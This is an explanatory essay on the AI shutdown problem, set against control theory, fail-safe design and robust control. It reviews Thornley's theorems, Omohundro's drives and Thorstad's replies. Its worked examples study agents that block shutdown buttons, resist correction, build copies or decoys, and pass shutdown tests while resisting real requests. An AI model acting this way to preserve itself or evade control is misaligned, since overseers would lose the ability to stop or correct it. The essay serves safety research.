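# The AI Shutdown Problem Compared with Control Theory, Human Supervisory Control and Neighbouring Traditions

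## What is being compared, and what is the charge?

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent (a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal) that stops when asked, does not try to prevent or cause the request, and otherwise does its job well. This behaviour is the simplest case of what AI safety researchers call corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without deceiving or obstructing the people who correct it.

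Engineers were building machines that people can stop long before anyone used the term "shutdown problem". Control theory studies how to steer a system using measurements of it. Fail-safe engineering deals with machines whose parts break, and human factors research studies the people who operate machines. Critics who work partly in these fields argue that AI safety researchers repeat older work or fail to use it where they need it.

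The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, separates two literatures on AI shutdown. One uses the difficulty of shutdown as evidence that AI endangers humanity. The other proposes designs for agents that stop when they should, and the comparison with engineering mainly concerns these designs.

### One heated room, described twice

A room with a heater and a thermostat illustrates most of the basic vocabulary of control theory. The plant is the system to steer, here the room and its heater. The controller is the thermostat, which steers the plant using measurements from a thermometer. The set-point is the temperature chosen on the dial, say 20 °C, and the error is the difference between the set-point and the measured temperature. At 18 °C the error is two degrees and the heater runs, and at 20 °C it stops. A draught from an open window is a disturbance, an influence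 on the plant that the controller does not set. The thermostat needs no information about the window, because the draught lowers the temperature, which increases the error and turns the heater back on.

A timer that ran the heater for twenty minutes every hour would also warm the room, but it would run the same way whether the window was open or shut, so it is not feedback control. The theory gets hard when heat arrives late or the thermometer is wrong, because a controller that reacts strongly to an old measurement makes the temperature swing instead of settle.

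Researchers who build learning agents would describe the same room as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward over time.

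Suppose a room is either cold or warm, and once an hour the agent chooses to heat or to idle. Heating a cold room makes it warm by the next hour with probability 0.9, and a warm room left unheated turns cold with probability 0.1. Heating a warm room keeps it warm, and idling in a cold one leaves it cold. The agent gains 3 for each warm hour and loses 1 for each hour of heating. The best policy is to heat when the room is cold and idle when it is warm, as a thermostat does. In the long run, the room is then warm nine hours in ten and the heater runs one hour in ten, for an average reward of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 an hour. Constant heating averages 3 − 1 = 2, and never heating averages 0.

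| In the room | In control theory | In an MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Room and heater | Plant | States and transition probabilities |
| Switching rule of the thermostat | Controller | Policy |
| Thermometer reading | Measurement | The state, as the agent observes it |
| 20 °C on the dial | Set-point | Reward for a warm room |
| Open window | Disturbance | Chance in the transitions |

The two descriptions differ in where the switching rule comes from. An engineer wrote the thermostat's rule. In an MDP, someone writes down the reward and a computation finds the rule. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds it by trial, without knowing the transition probabilities beforehand. According to *Maximum Principles* (2026), a post from a graduate seminar on feedback and learning, everyone in machine learning classes treats control as a special kind of optimisation problem. The computation assigns a value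 to every action on its list, including any that change the chance that a person switches the machine off, and this can create an incentive to resist shutdown.

### Corrigibility and its four requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term to AI safety and set four minimum requirements for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
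2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

They then studied a miniature version, an agent with a shutdown button, and asked for a utility function (a score that the agent maximises) with five features. It should reward shutting down after a press, give the agent no reason to prevent a press, and give it no reason to cause one. It should favour building other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should leave the agent to pursue its ordinary task. These features don't require the agent to repair a broken button, and they cover deception only where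 it affects the button, so an agent could have all five and still fall short of corrigibility. The team knew of no function that had all five.

Soares and colleagues concede that making a simple program stop at the press of a button is straightforward. The problem they study arises when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building another agent that has no button. They reject putting restraints on an agent that has reason to resist, though this might seem the natural engineering remedy. They compare it to fixing a toaster design that will burn the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil. They want a design in which the incentive to resist never arises.

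In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley narrowed the task to the three conditions in the definition of the shutdown problem above. Thorstad loosens this version by replacing the button with a shutdown request, applying the conditions only in stated circumstances, and dropping the ban on causing the request. He drops the ban because an agent whose actions are heading for a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

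### Three meanings of "control"

Control engineers use "control" to mean steering. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how different fields use the word, takes one definition from a textbook by Doyle and others, in which the aim is to make some output *y* behave as desired by manipulating some input *u*. In the heated room, *y* is the temperature and *u* is the heater setting. Under this definition, the plant (the system being controlled) makes no choices of its own.

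Soldiers and managers use "control" to mean authority. Chin and colleagues quote a military definition of control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. Subordinates, unlike a room with a thermostat, can understand orders and disobey them. Most writing on corrigibility uses the word in this sense. *Human Control* (2023), for instance, compares algorithms by whether they give an agent reason to prepare for shutdown instructions and to avoid building incorrigible subagents.

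Human factors researchers mean supervision, and their standard term is supervisory control, in which a person monitors automation and intervenes instead of operating the system directly. In the workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define it more fully. One or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through its sensors and effectors. Modern aircraft crews and nuclear power station operators work this way. There are two loops, a fast one that the computer runs and a slow one that passes through a person. Sheridan and Hennessy add that such a system can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. The supervisor's mistakes can still affect the system, even though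 the supervisor does less of the work by hand.

All three accounts include a stop button, which makes it easy for people to argue past one another. Someone concerned with steering treats a press as one more input signal. Someone concerned with authority treats it as an order, which the agent may or may not follow. Someone who studies supervision looks first at the person, who may press late or not at all.

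Chin and colleagues complain that people who write about "loss of control" to AI seldom establish what control is. They propose defining it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for example when automation erodes the skills they need to reach their goals. That is a real concern, but it lies outside the shutdown problem, because an agent that obeyed every shutdown request could still cause it.

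### The critics

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) makes control theory's charge against alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend). He argues that much of this research consists of observations about particular models and lacks the formal framework needed to generalise results or compare techniques. He lists six gaps, including a lack of formal guarantees, badly specified objectives and failures under conditions not covered in training. For each, he names a tool from control theory that could help.

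His worked example shows what he has in mind. Let *w* be the parameters of a neural network, *u* the update that the training algorithm applies at each step, and *y* a score for the network's behaviour, such as a measure of toxicity:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

Here ξ and *v* are random noise and *c* is a known vector that turns parameters into a score. The task is to choose updates that keep *y* near a target. As in the heated room example, the network is the plant, the training algorithm is the thermostat and the toxicity score is the thermometer. Textbook methods then give the best update rule.

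It is also control only in the sense of steering. The equations don't model the network as making choices, and the noise follows a bell curve whatever the trainer plans to do next. Perrier does suggest game-theoretic control for deceptive systems, which would require modelling a second party with its own aims. He expects the objection that no one can write down a usable mathematical model of a large language model. He replies that stochastic control, which builds randomness into its models, can aim for high-probability safety bounds where absolute guarantees are out of reach. This still requires a model good enough to compute those probabilities, and his own example uses the simplest one available.

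Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, a post to accompany a lecture at Berkeley, begins with a similar complaint about AI research but is nearly as hard on control theory, his own field. AI researchers, he writes, "just do stuff" and patch the bugs, whereas control theorists want advanced mathematics before anyone builds anything, because their failures bring down aeroplanes. The two fields meet in optimal control, the theory of choosing actions to optimise a stated objective. Even problems of modest length and complexity there are too hard to solve exactly. The best-behaved special case has reassuring safety margins, but these vanish once the controller has to estimate the state of the plant from noisy measurements. Robust control, which designs for every plant and disturbance within a stated set, can restore some of the margin, but it is harder and takes more computation. Recht says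 real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes. His remarks on AI safety are closer to a jibe than an argument, and he does not discuss corrigibility. The post is still awkward for Perrier, who wants to borrow guarantees from Recht's field.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object instead that the categories of AI safety describe flaws in a design, while deployed systems fail through the people and organisations around them. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Although the case looks like what AI safety researchers call "absent supervision", Uber's managers could review the operators' behaviour afterwards, but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board wrote of an "inadequate safety culture".

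In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, after its system failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the car but took no action. The National Transportation Safety Board named overreliance on automation among the causes. Raji and Dobbe treat the override as a case of safe interruptibility, which stretches the term. Safe interruptibility means that being interrupted during learning does not teach an agent to avoid or seek interruption, and nobody interrupted the system at Williston.

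Their evidence is a few cases that they chose themselves, in what they describe as an initial investigation, and neither car could have resisted its driver. The crashes therefore cannot show whether an agent that resists is something new. They do show that a stop control can work perfectly without saving anyone. The four requirements of Soares and colleagues do not address that failure, because they all concern the agent.

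The other side's claim to novelty is limited to AI. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, argues for a new framework because "existing tools in the field of AI are not up to the task". That may well be right, but it leaves open whether another field had the tools.

### Three tests

"This is old work" can mean that someone else posed the problem, that someone else solved it, or that a known solution would work for the shutdown problem unchanged. A critic can be right about one of these claims and wrong about the others, so each comparison needs three tests.

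**Is the problem statement the same?** Two problems can be compared by writing both in the same terms: who acts, what each party can observe and do, and what counts as success. A heater with an off switch stops on request and never tries to prevent the request, so it formally meets two of Thornley's conditions. But it meets the ban on prevention only because it can do nothing except heat and idle. A problem in which the machine has no action that affects the switch is different from one in which it does, even if the two are described in similar words.

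**Does the old solution carry over?** This comparison applies the older method to the new problem and checks which requirements it satisfies. A fuse in the heater's supply cuts the power whatever the thermostat does. The same fuse would stop a computer running an AI agent, but not a second agent that the first had started on another machine, a possibility that Soares and colleagues list. The fuse therefore covers part of the first requirement and none of the fourth.

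**Do the old assumptions still hold?** *Small World Models* (2026), a later post from the same seminar as *Maximum Principles*, says control engineering assumes a reasonably reliable, reasonably simple system with inputs and outputs, consistent enough that a design from the laboratory will work on the road. An agent that behaves differently in testing and in use would violate that assumption. Assumptions about people can also fail, as the driver in Williston showed. When an assumption fails, the old method may still work most of the time, but the old proof no longer applies.

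## Why would an agent resist being switched off?

Suppose an agent has a single task, with a reward of 10 for finishing it and 0 if people stop it halfway. The agent expects people to press its shutdown button with probability 0.4 before it finishes. It can block the button, but doing so reduces its reward by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If it blocks the button, it always finishes, and its reward is 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore blocks the button.

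The 0 means only that the task is unfinished, and none of these numbers stands for a wish to survive. If a stopped task were also worth 10, perhaps because somebody else would complete it, leaving the button alone would be worth 10 and blocking it 9, so the same agent would leave it alone. If a stopped task were worth 12, leaving the button alone would be worth 10.8. An agent that could press the button itself, with 1 deducted for doing so, would get 11 and would therefore press it.

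With the original numbers, the agent does better by blocking whenever the chance of a press is above 0.1. Blocking can be better even if it is unreliable. A block that only cut the chance of a press from 0.4 to 0.2 would have an expected value of 8 − 1 = 7, compared with 6 for not blocking.

The example is an MDP with one decision, and any textbook method for solving MDPs gives the same answer. This result did not arise in the heated room because the agent there could only heat or idle. An engineer might make the button harder to block, and in this example any penalty above 4 for blocking it is enough. That remedy works as long as the agent finds no other way to avoid shutdown with a lower penalty.

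### The same behaviour from many goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that a system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal will tend to resist being switched off, almost whatever the goal is and however people built the system. He called such a tendency a "drive", meaning that a system will show it unless its designers explicitly counteract it. In a short talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot cannot play chess while it is off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very low by its own standard.

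Omohundro's reason for expecting such systems comes from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by its own preferences. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is open to losses of this kind. Omohundro expects a system that can improve itself to find and remove such weaknesses. That last step is a prediction about how future systems will behave, which the theorem does not establish.

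In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro extended his chess robot example. Nothing in a score for winning chess games counts against killing a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the robot. The robot would also resist attempts to make it value checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. The argument therefore applies to correction as well as shutdown, and Soares and colleagues required a corrigible agent to tolerate both. Omohundro proposed building cooperative goals into the systems and creating laws and enforcement for them.

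The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that some means, including self-preservation, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He called this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated it with a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, and he expected self-preservation to follow from "more or less any definite objective". In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer points out that "more or less" leaves room for exceptions and explores one of them, an AI whose main goal is to be shut down.

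Thorstad finds a gap in the argument. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but it may have other goals that count against staying on. In the button example, if blocking also sets back a second goal by 5, it is worth only 4, less than the 6 for leaving the button alone. The agent's choice depends on which goals it has and how much each one weighs, and instrumental convergence does not specify those weights. Thorstad adds that the argument needs even more support to show that agents will resist shutdown when their actions are leading to an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe would also wreck many of the goals an agent might have.

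Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the thesis, assuming that an agent's basic desires are drawn at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards keeping one's present desires. Blocking the button fits the first bias, because it replaces a gamble with a guaranteed 9. But these biases only make such choices more likely, which is a much weaker claim than Omohundro's about almost every sufficiently powerful system.

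### Thornley's setting

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems about preferences rather than making claims about "many goals". Thornley's three conditions are that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that never did anything useful could meet the first two. Thornley includes the third because developers may choose a useful but unsafe agent if the only safe ones are useless.

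Thornley limits the problem to agents that can interfere with their own shutdown. This excludes MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. He is fairly confident that MuZero, like the heater, does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them if it did.

Thornley's model resembles an MDP, with states, actions and probabilities, but it has no reward function because he is describing an agent after its training. The agent instead has preferences between trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, and between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. The agent need not have wants in any rich sense, as long as it acts as if it did, and its preferences need not be expressed as numbers. Thornley's theorems therefore cover a wider class of agents than the earlier, related results of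 Soares and colleagues, which apply to agents that maximise expected utility.

The first theorem concerns an agent in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, where it has three options. If it chooses Leave, people keep full control of the button, and the agent expects it to be pressed with probability *g*. Prevent lowers that probability to *f*, and Cause raises it to *h*. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down at once; otherwise it keeps running. The three actions affect only the probability that the button is pressed.

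Thornley then makes six assumptions about the agent.

| Assumption | In plain words | An agent that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The ranking of two lotteries stays the same whatever else is on offer | Changes its ranking of X and Y when Z becomes available |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what will follow each action and judges the action by that | Does not think even one step ahead |
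| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Two histories that differ only in whether the agent tampered with the button are equally good | Dislikes (or likes) tampering for its own sake |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference | Minds which of two equally good prizes is likelier |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Can prefer cities in a circle |
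| Better Chances | Preferring X to Y goes together with preferring a higher chance of X | Prefers X but not a better chance of getting it |

The third assumption is only that the agent does not mind having tampered with the button along the way. It may still care a great deal whether the button ends up pressed.

### The First Theorem and its proof

Thornley's First Theorem applies to agents that satisfy all six assumptions and are in a shutdown-influencing state. Such an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what follows when the button stays unpressed, and Cause if it prefers what follows when the button is pressed.

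To prove the first half, let P be the lottery the agent expects after a press and U the lottery it expects without one.

1. There are three versions of P, one for each action the agent might have taken, and they differ only in the record of that action. The agent does not mind tampering, so it ranks every trajectory in one version equally with its counterpart in the others. By the assumption about shifted probabilities, it then ranks the three versions of P equally. The same goes for the three versions of U.
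2. Suppose the agent prefers U to P in one version. Transitivity carries that preference over to the other versions.
3. Leave gives P with probability *g*, and Prevent gives P with the smaller probability *f*. By Better Chances, the agent prefers the lottery in which P is less likely.
4. By Backward Induction, the agent judges each action by the lottery it leads to. It therefore prefers Prevent to Leave, and the same steps show that it prefers Prevent to Cause. Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action that it ranks below another one available to it, so it chooses Prevent.

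Swapping U and P in these steps proves the other half. For example, if the task is worth 10 and *g* = 0.4, *f* = 0.2 and *h* = 1, then Leave is worth 6, Prevent 8 and Cause 0.

Most of the assumptions are hard to give up. An agent that broke Backward Induction or Better Chances would be of little use. Thornley cannot see how breaking Transitivity, or the assumption about shifted probabilities, would help keep an agent under control. That leaves Option Set Independence and the agent's indifference to tampering as the more promising assumptions to give up.

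The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that this exception is narrow. It adds an assumption called Completeness, which rules out gaps in the agent's preferences. A person has such a gap if they cannot rank two careers and still cannot rank them after one employer offers an extra £100. Someone indifferent between the careers would choose the one with the extra £100. Without gaps, an agent with no preference between two options must be indifferent, so the slightest improvement to either one creates a preference.

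Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 it prefers one length of run to the other, so by the First Theorem it has a reason to tamper. Thornley admits that a real agent's preferences would be less tidy, but he expects the lesson to carry over to any agent that discriminates enough between outcomes to be useful. Several proposals try to reshape these preferences, and Thornley's own work in progress drops Completeness.

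### When tampering has a price

Strictly, the First Theorem does not apply to the button example, because it assumes that tampering changes only the chance of a press, and the agent in the example also loses 1 by blocking the button. Real tampering would also take time and computing power that the agent could have spent on its task. Thornley's Third Theorem deals with this by taking into account how patient the agent is, meaning how readily it gives up something now for more later.

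Suppose the fact-finding agent is modestly patient and would rather find 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first. Suppose also that it is indifferent between finding nothing in the step just before shutdown and shutting down one step earlier. Then it would rather find nothing in the first step and 101 facts in the second than find 50 in the first and be shut down. It would give up 50 facts in the first step to keep running for a second. A more patient agent would give up more, and an agent that preferred the button to be pressed would make sacrifices to cause a press.

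The theorem is about how the agent ranks histories. It does not show that the agent will ever get the chance to gain an extra step by making that sacrifice, so Thornley says only that the theorem "suggests" his conclusion. He considers training agents to be impatient, but impatience also makes them less useful. Such training would work only if tampering always required a greater sacrifice than the agent was willing to make.

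The other way out is to train the agent to dislike tampering, which violates the assumption of indifference. Thornley worries that the dislike might be too narrow. An agent punished for blocking the button could still build a decoy, talk people out of pressing the real one, or make copies of itself that ignore the button. He also worries that nobody can yet tell from the outside whether training has produced a general aversion to tampering or only aversions to particular kinds.

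The dislike might also be too weak. If the agent in the button example has a dislike of blocking that lowers the value of blocking by 5, that value drops to 4, and the agent leaves the button alone throughout training. If it later meets a task worth 100, leaving the button alone is worth 60 and blocking it is worth 100 − 1 − 5 = 94, so it blocks the button.

### What a request changes

Thorstad does not dispute the proof, and he sets aside the objections of some philosophers and economists who reject principles like Backward Induction and Transitivity. He objects that the theorem describes the wrong moment. Thornley's agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it for anything, and Thorstad wants to know what it does after a request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it picks up on a walk than not, but would rather drop it once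 he tells it to. The first preference is unconditional, and the second is conditional on a request. He adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

In this extended model, a request makes a press more likely and is also evidence that something will go badly wrong if the agent carries on. Suppose the agent in the button example puts a value of −100 on serious harm to people. After a request, it believes with probability *q* that finishing its task would do such harm, and it is certain that people will press the button unless it blocks the button. Letting them press is worth 0. Blocking is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* − 1, or 9 − 110*q*, which is negative once *q* is above about 0.08. An urgent warning that raised *q* to 0.2 would therefore make the agent let people press. All six of Thornley's assumptions can still hold. The agent now prefers the press,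 so the theorem implies that it will try to cause one. Thornley's second condition forbids that, but Thorstad, who dropped the ban on causing requests, would allow it. The off-switch game, a model in which a robot unsure of what a person wants can wait and let the person decide, uses the same idea.

The effect depends on why the shutdown is requested. Someone who shuts an agent down to save electricity gives it little evidence of harm. With *q* at 0.01, blocking is worth 7.9, so the agent resists. Thorstad is concerned with requests made to avert a catastrophe, but Thornley's first condition covers every press of the button.

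Thorstad also objects to the assumption of indifference. An agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between a history in which they asked it to stop and it complied, and one in which they asked and it blocked the button. Such an agent violates the assumption, so the First Theorem does not apply to it.

This works for an agent that cares about people's wishes, but not for one that merely obeys the requests it receives. Take the original numbers, but let the agent act before any request arrives. If a request will come with probability 0.4 and the agent will always comply, leaving the channel open is worth 6, while cutting it off beforehand, with a penalty of 1, is worth 9. Similarly, a dog that always drops things on command could still learn to stay out of earshot. In Thorstad's version of the problem, the agent must not prevent requests, so it has to care about wishes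 that nobody has yet expressed to it. An agent that treats requests as evidence is better placed because it has a reason to want to hear them.

### An agent that already cares

The natural reply to Thorstad is that he assumes an agent with the right values. The button example did not originally include the −100 for harm. Without it, blocking is worth 9 however strong a sign of disaster the request is, provided that the disaster does not spoil the task. An agent that does not care about people's wishes also has no reason to avoid defying them.

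Thorstad anticipates this. In his view, Thornley's defenders can assume that future agents will be badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, but they need to state that assumption and argue for it. Thornley argues that it is hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad thinks an agent that sometimes fails to do so is still very different from one that cares so little that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but will not eat him. He answers Thornley's doubts about training an aversion in the same way, arguing that developers would need to train that particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to ignore such warnings.

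The dispute is about whether ordinary training will make a capable agent care more about people's wishes than about whatever it stands to gain by carrying on. The theorems cannot settle this, because they take the agent's preferences as given. Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence. The two philosophers also set different standards of proof. Thornley wants to be sure that an agent will not tamper with its button, and a dog's good nature is not enough for that, even if most agents turn out to share it. Thorstad asks whether the theorem gives us much reason to expect a catastrophe, and it does not without a further argument about what agents will care about.

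## Do fail-safe design and robust control already cover the off-switch?

Thornley and Thorstad disagree about what an agent would prefer. Engineers who fit stop buttons to machines such as lathes can ignore that question, because the machines have no preferences, and concentrate on the path from the button to the motor. If an agent's stop button always worked, its preferences about shutdown might not matter much.

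### How engineers make machines stop

Fail-safe design aims to leave a system in a safe state when a part fails in a way the designers foresaw. One of its basic principles is that a machine should need power to keep going and none to stop. For example, an electric current can hold a fuel valve open against a spring. The current stops if someone presses the stop button, a cable breaks or the power fails, and the spring then closes the valve. Engineers call this principle "de-energise to trip", where a trip is a safety shutdown. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites that handle dangerous substances, recommends it for the valves and switches that carry out a shutdown, which are often the least reliable part of the shutdown system.

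A dead-man's switch applies the same idea to the operator. A train fitted with one runs only while the driver holds down a handle or pedal, so it stops if the driver collapses. The equivalent for a computer program is a permission that expires every hour unless a person renews it, so the program would stop if its connection broke or its overseer was absent. The calculation in the button example would stay the same, however, if the agent could forge a renewal as easily as it could block the button.

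The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out how an emergency stop should work. A single human action must trigger it. It must be available at all times, override the machine's other functions and stay in force until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts at once, and a category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, then cuts it. Designers choose between them by assessing the risks, since a sudden loss of power can itself be dangerous, for example if a magnet is holding the workpiece.

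Under the same standard, nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. The designer has to make sure in advance that stopping does no harm, which is hard to do for an AI agent. If the agent is halfway through moving a company's records between databases, an abrupt stop could do more damage than letting it finish. A category 1 stop would give it time to put the records in order, but the overseers would then depend on the agent to carry out its own shutdown. Overseers who did not trust it would want a time limit after which the power went off, whether or not it had finished.

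### A safety function outside the main controller

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics. A safety function detects a particular danger and brings the equipment to a safe state. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes one for a pipe whose pressure must not exceed 48 bar. Three sensors measure the pressure, a logic unit acts when at least two of them show that it has reached the limit, and either of two valves can then stop the flow.

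According to HSE, a shutdown system like this should be sufficiently independent of the controller that runs the process day to day. Otherwise the fault that raises the pressure could also disable the shutdown. Engineers have to consider shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance staff. HSE also says it is normally practicable for a trip signal to act directly on the last switch in the chain, without passing through programmable electronics. It regards using a learning system to control a process directly as novel and in need of its own risk assessment.

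Older plants kept the controller and the safety system physically apart. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, describes integrated designs as increasingly common, and in a few plants the two systems share a logic unit. Engineers must then establish independence in other ways, such as separate inputs and outputs or different processors. An AI agent that can edit files on the computer that holds its stop routine has less separation than any of these designs.

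Independence here means independence from faults. Under IEC 61508, analysts should consider malevolent or unauthorised action when they list hazards, but other standards cover the security measures. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe safety as concerning harm that a system may do to its surroundings, and security as concerning harm that the surroundings may do to the system. An agent that attacks its own stop button fits neither description, because the attacker is the equipment that the safety function is meant to stop.

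### Missed trips and false trips

Vatn (2022) explains in *TPK4120*, a set of university course notes, that a safety system must act when the danger occurs and must not act when there is no danger. Engineers call acting when there is no danger a spurious trip. IEC 61508 classes the faults behind spurious trips as "safe failures", because they leave the equipment in a safe state. But Ye warns that frequent false trips make operators lose trust in the system and bypass it, and that every restart is another chance for human error. Thornley's demand that an agent be useful as well as obedient rests on similar reasoning.

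Voting between sensors trades missed emergencies against false alarms. Suppose a sensor develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year, any of which would make it miss a real emergency, and engineers test it once a year. The chance that it has failed rises from 0 just after a test to about 0.02 just before the next, averaging about 0.01. Suppose the sensor also raises false alarms at a rate of 0.01 a year. A plant with one such sensor will miss about one emergency in 100 and shut down unnecessarily about once in 100 years.

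With three sensors and a rule that any two must agree, the plant misses an emergency only if two sensors are dead at once. The chance that a given pair is dead averages 0.02² ÷ 3 over the year. There are three pairs, so the total is 0.02² = 0.0004, or one missed emergency in 2,500. A false shutdown requires a second false alarm while the first is still in place. The first can come from any of the three sensors, at a combined rate of 0.03 a year, and the second from either of the other two, at 0.02 a year. If a false alarm persists for half a year on average, the rate of false shutdowns is 0.03 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0003 a year.

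| Sensors that must agree | Emergencies missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 years |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 50 years |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in about 3,300 years |

PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for oil refiners, gives the same results but warns against using such simple formulas for a real plant. Two-out-of-three voting misses fewer emergencies and causes fewer false shutdowns than a single sensor. Compared with a rule that lets either of two sensors stop the plant, it misses three times as many emergencies but causes far fewer false shutdowns. A person with a button is much less reliable. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in 10, or one in 100 with exceptional care.

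Voting helps less when the sensors fail together. If a tenth of the hidden faults strike all three at once, perhaps because one technician calibrated them all wrongly, the chance of a miss rises from 0.0004 to 0.9² × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0013. If every fault is shared, the chance is 0.01, the same as for a single sensor. Three copies of one language model watching an agent would probably do little better than one copy, because a message that fooled one would be likely to fool the others.

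The calculation also assumes that faults are unrelated to emergencies. Vatn notes that the "probability of failure on demand" is, despite its name, just the chance that the system is out of action at a given time, whether or not anyone needs it then. For a corroding sensor, this is usually close to the chance of failure when the system is needed, but the two can be very different for an agent that can tell when people are about to stop it. Suppose the agent blocks its stop function for one hour a year, the hour in which people try to use it. The function would fail every time anyone needed it, but it would be out of action for only 1/8,760 of the year, or about 0.0001, which satisfies the second-highest of the four reliability levels in IEC 61508.

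Regular testing might not reveal the problem. HSE wants engineers to test a trip under the conditions they would expect in a real one. This works for a valve, but an agent that could tell a test from a genuine request could let every test succeed and still resist a real shutdown.

### Steering a plant that nobody knows exactly

Fail-safe design stops a plant after something has gone wrong. Robust control keeps a plant steady even though its designer knows it only roughly, by finding one controller that works for every plant and disturbance in a stated set.

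Take a chemical reactor in which the reaction gives off heat. Let *x* be its temperature in degrees above the set-point. Without cooling, an error grows by about 20 per cent a minute. The controller measures *x* every minute and removes *k* degrees of heat for each degree of error:

x(t+1) = (1.2 + δ − k)·x(t) + d(t)

Here δ is what the engineer does not know about the reactor, and it can be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3. The disturbance *d* is at most 0.5 degrees a minute in either direction.

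An engineer can use the small-gain theorem to check whether a value of *k* is good enough. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. The engineer splits the loop into an unknown part, which turns *x* into δ·*x* and has a gain of at most 0.3, and a known part, which contains everything else. With *k* = 0.7, the known part carries half of each error into the next minute. A steady push of 1 degree a minute therefore builds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 degrees, so the known part has a gain of 2. The theorem guarantees that the loop is stable if the product of the two gains is below 1. Here the product is at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the controller works for every reactor in the set.

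With weaker cooling, *k* = 0.4, the known part carries over 0.8 of each error and its gain is 5. The product is 1.5, so the guarantee no longer holds. In the worst case, δ = 0.3, the error grows by 10 per cent a minute. Cooling that is too strong also fails. With *k* = 2 the product is again 1.5, and if δ = −0.3 the temperature swings from too hot to too cold and back, further each time.

The worst disturbance is just as easy to handle. With *k* = 0.7 and the worst reactor, at most 0.8 of each error survives to the next minute, so the disturbance can never push the error past 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 degrees if it starts below that. This holds wherever the disturbance comes from, even if an enemy chose δ and *d* afresh every minute to do as much damage as possible. Robust control therefore works against deliberate attacks as well as natural disturbances, as long as they stay within the stated limits.

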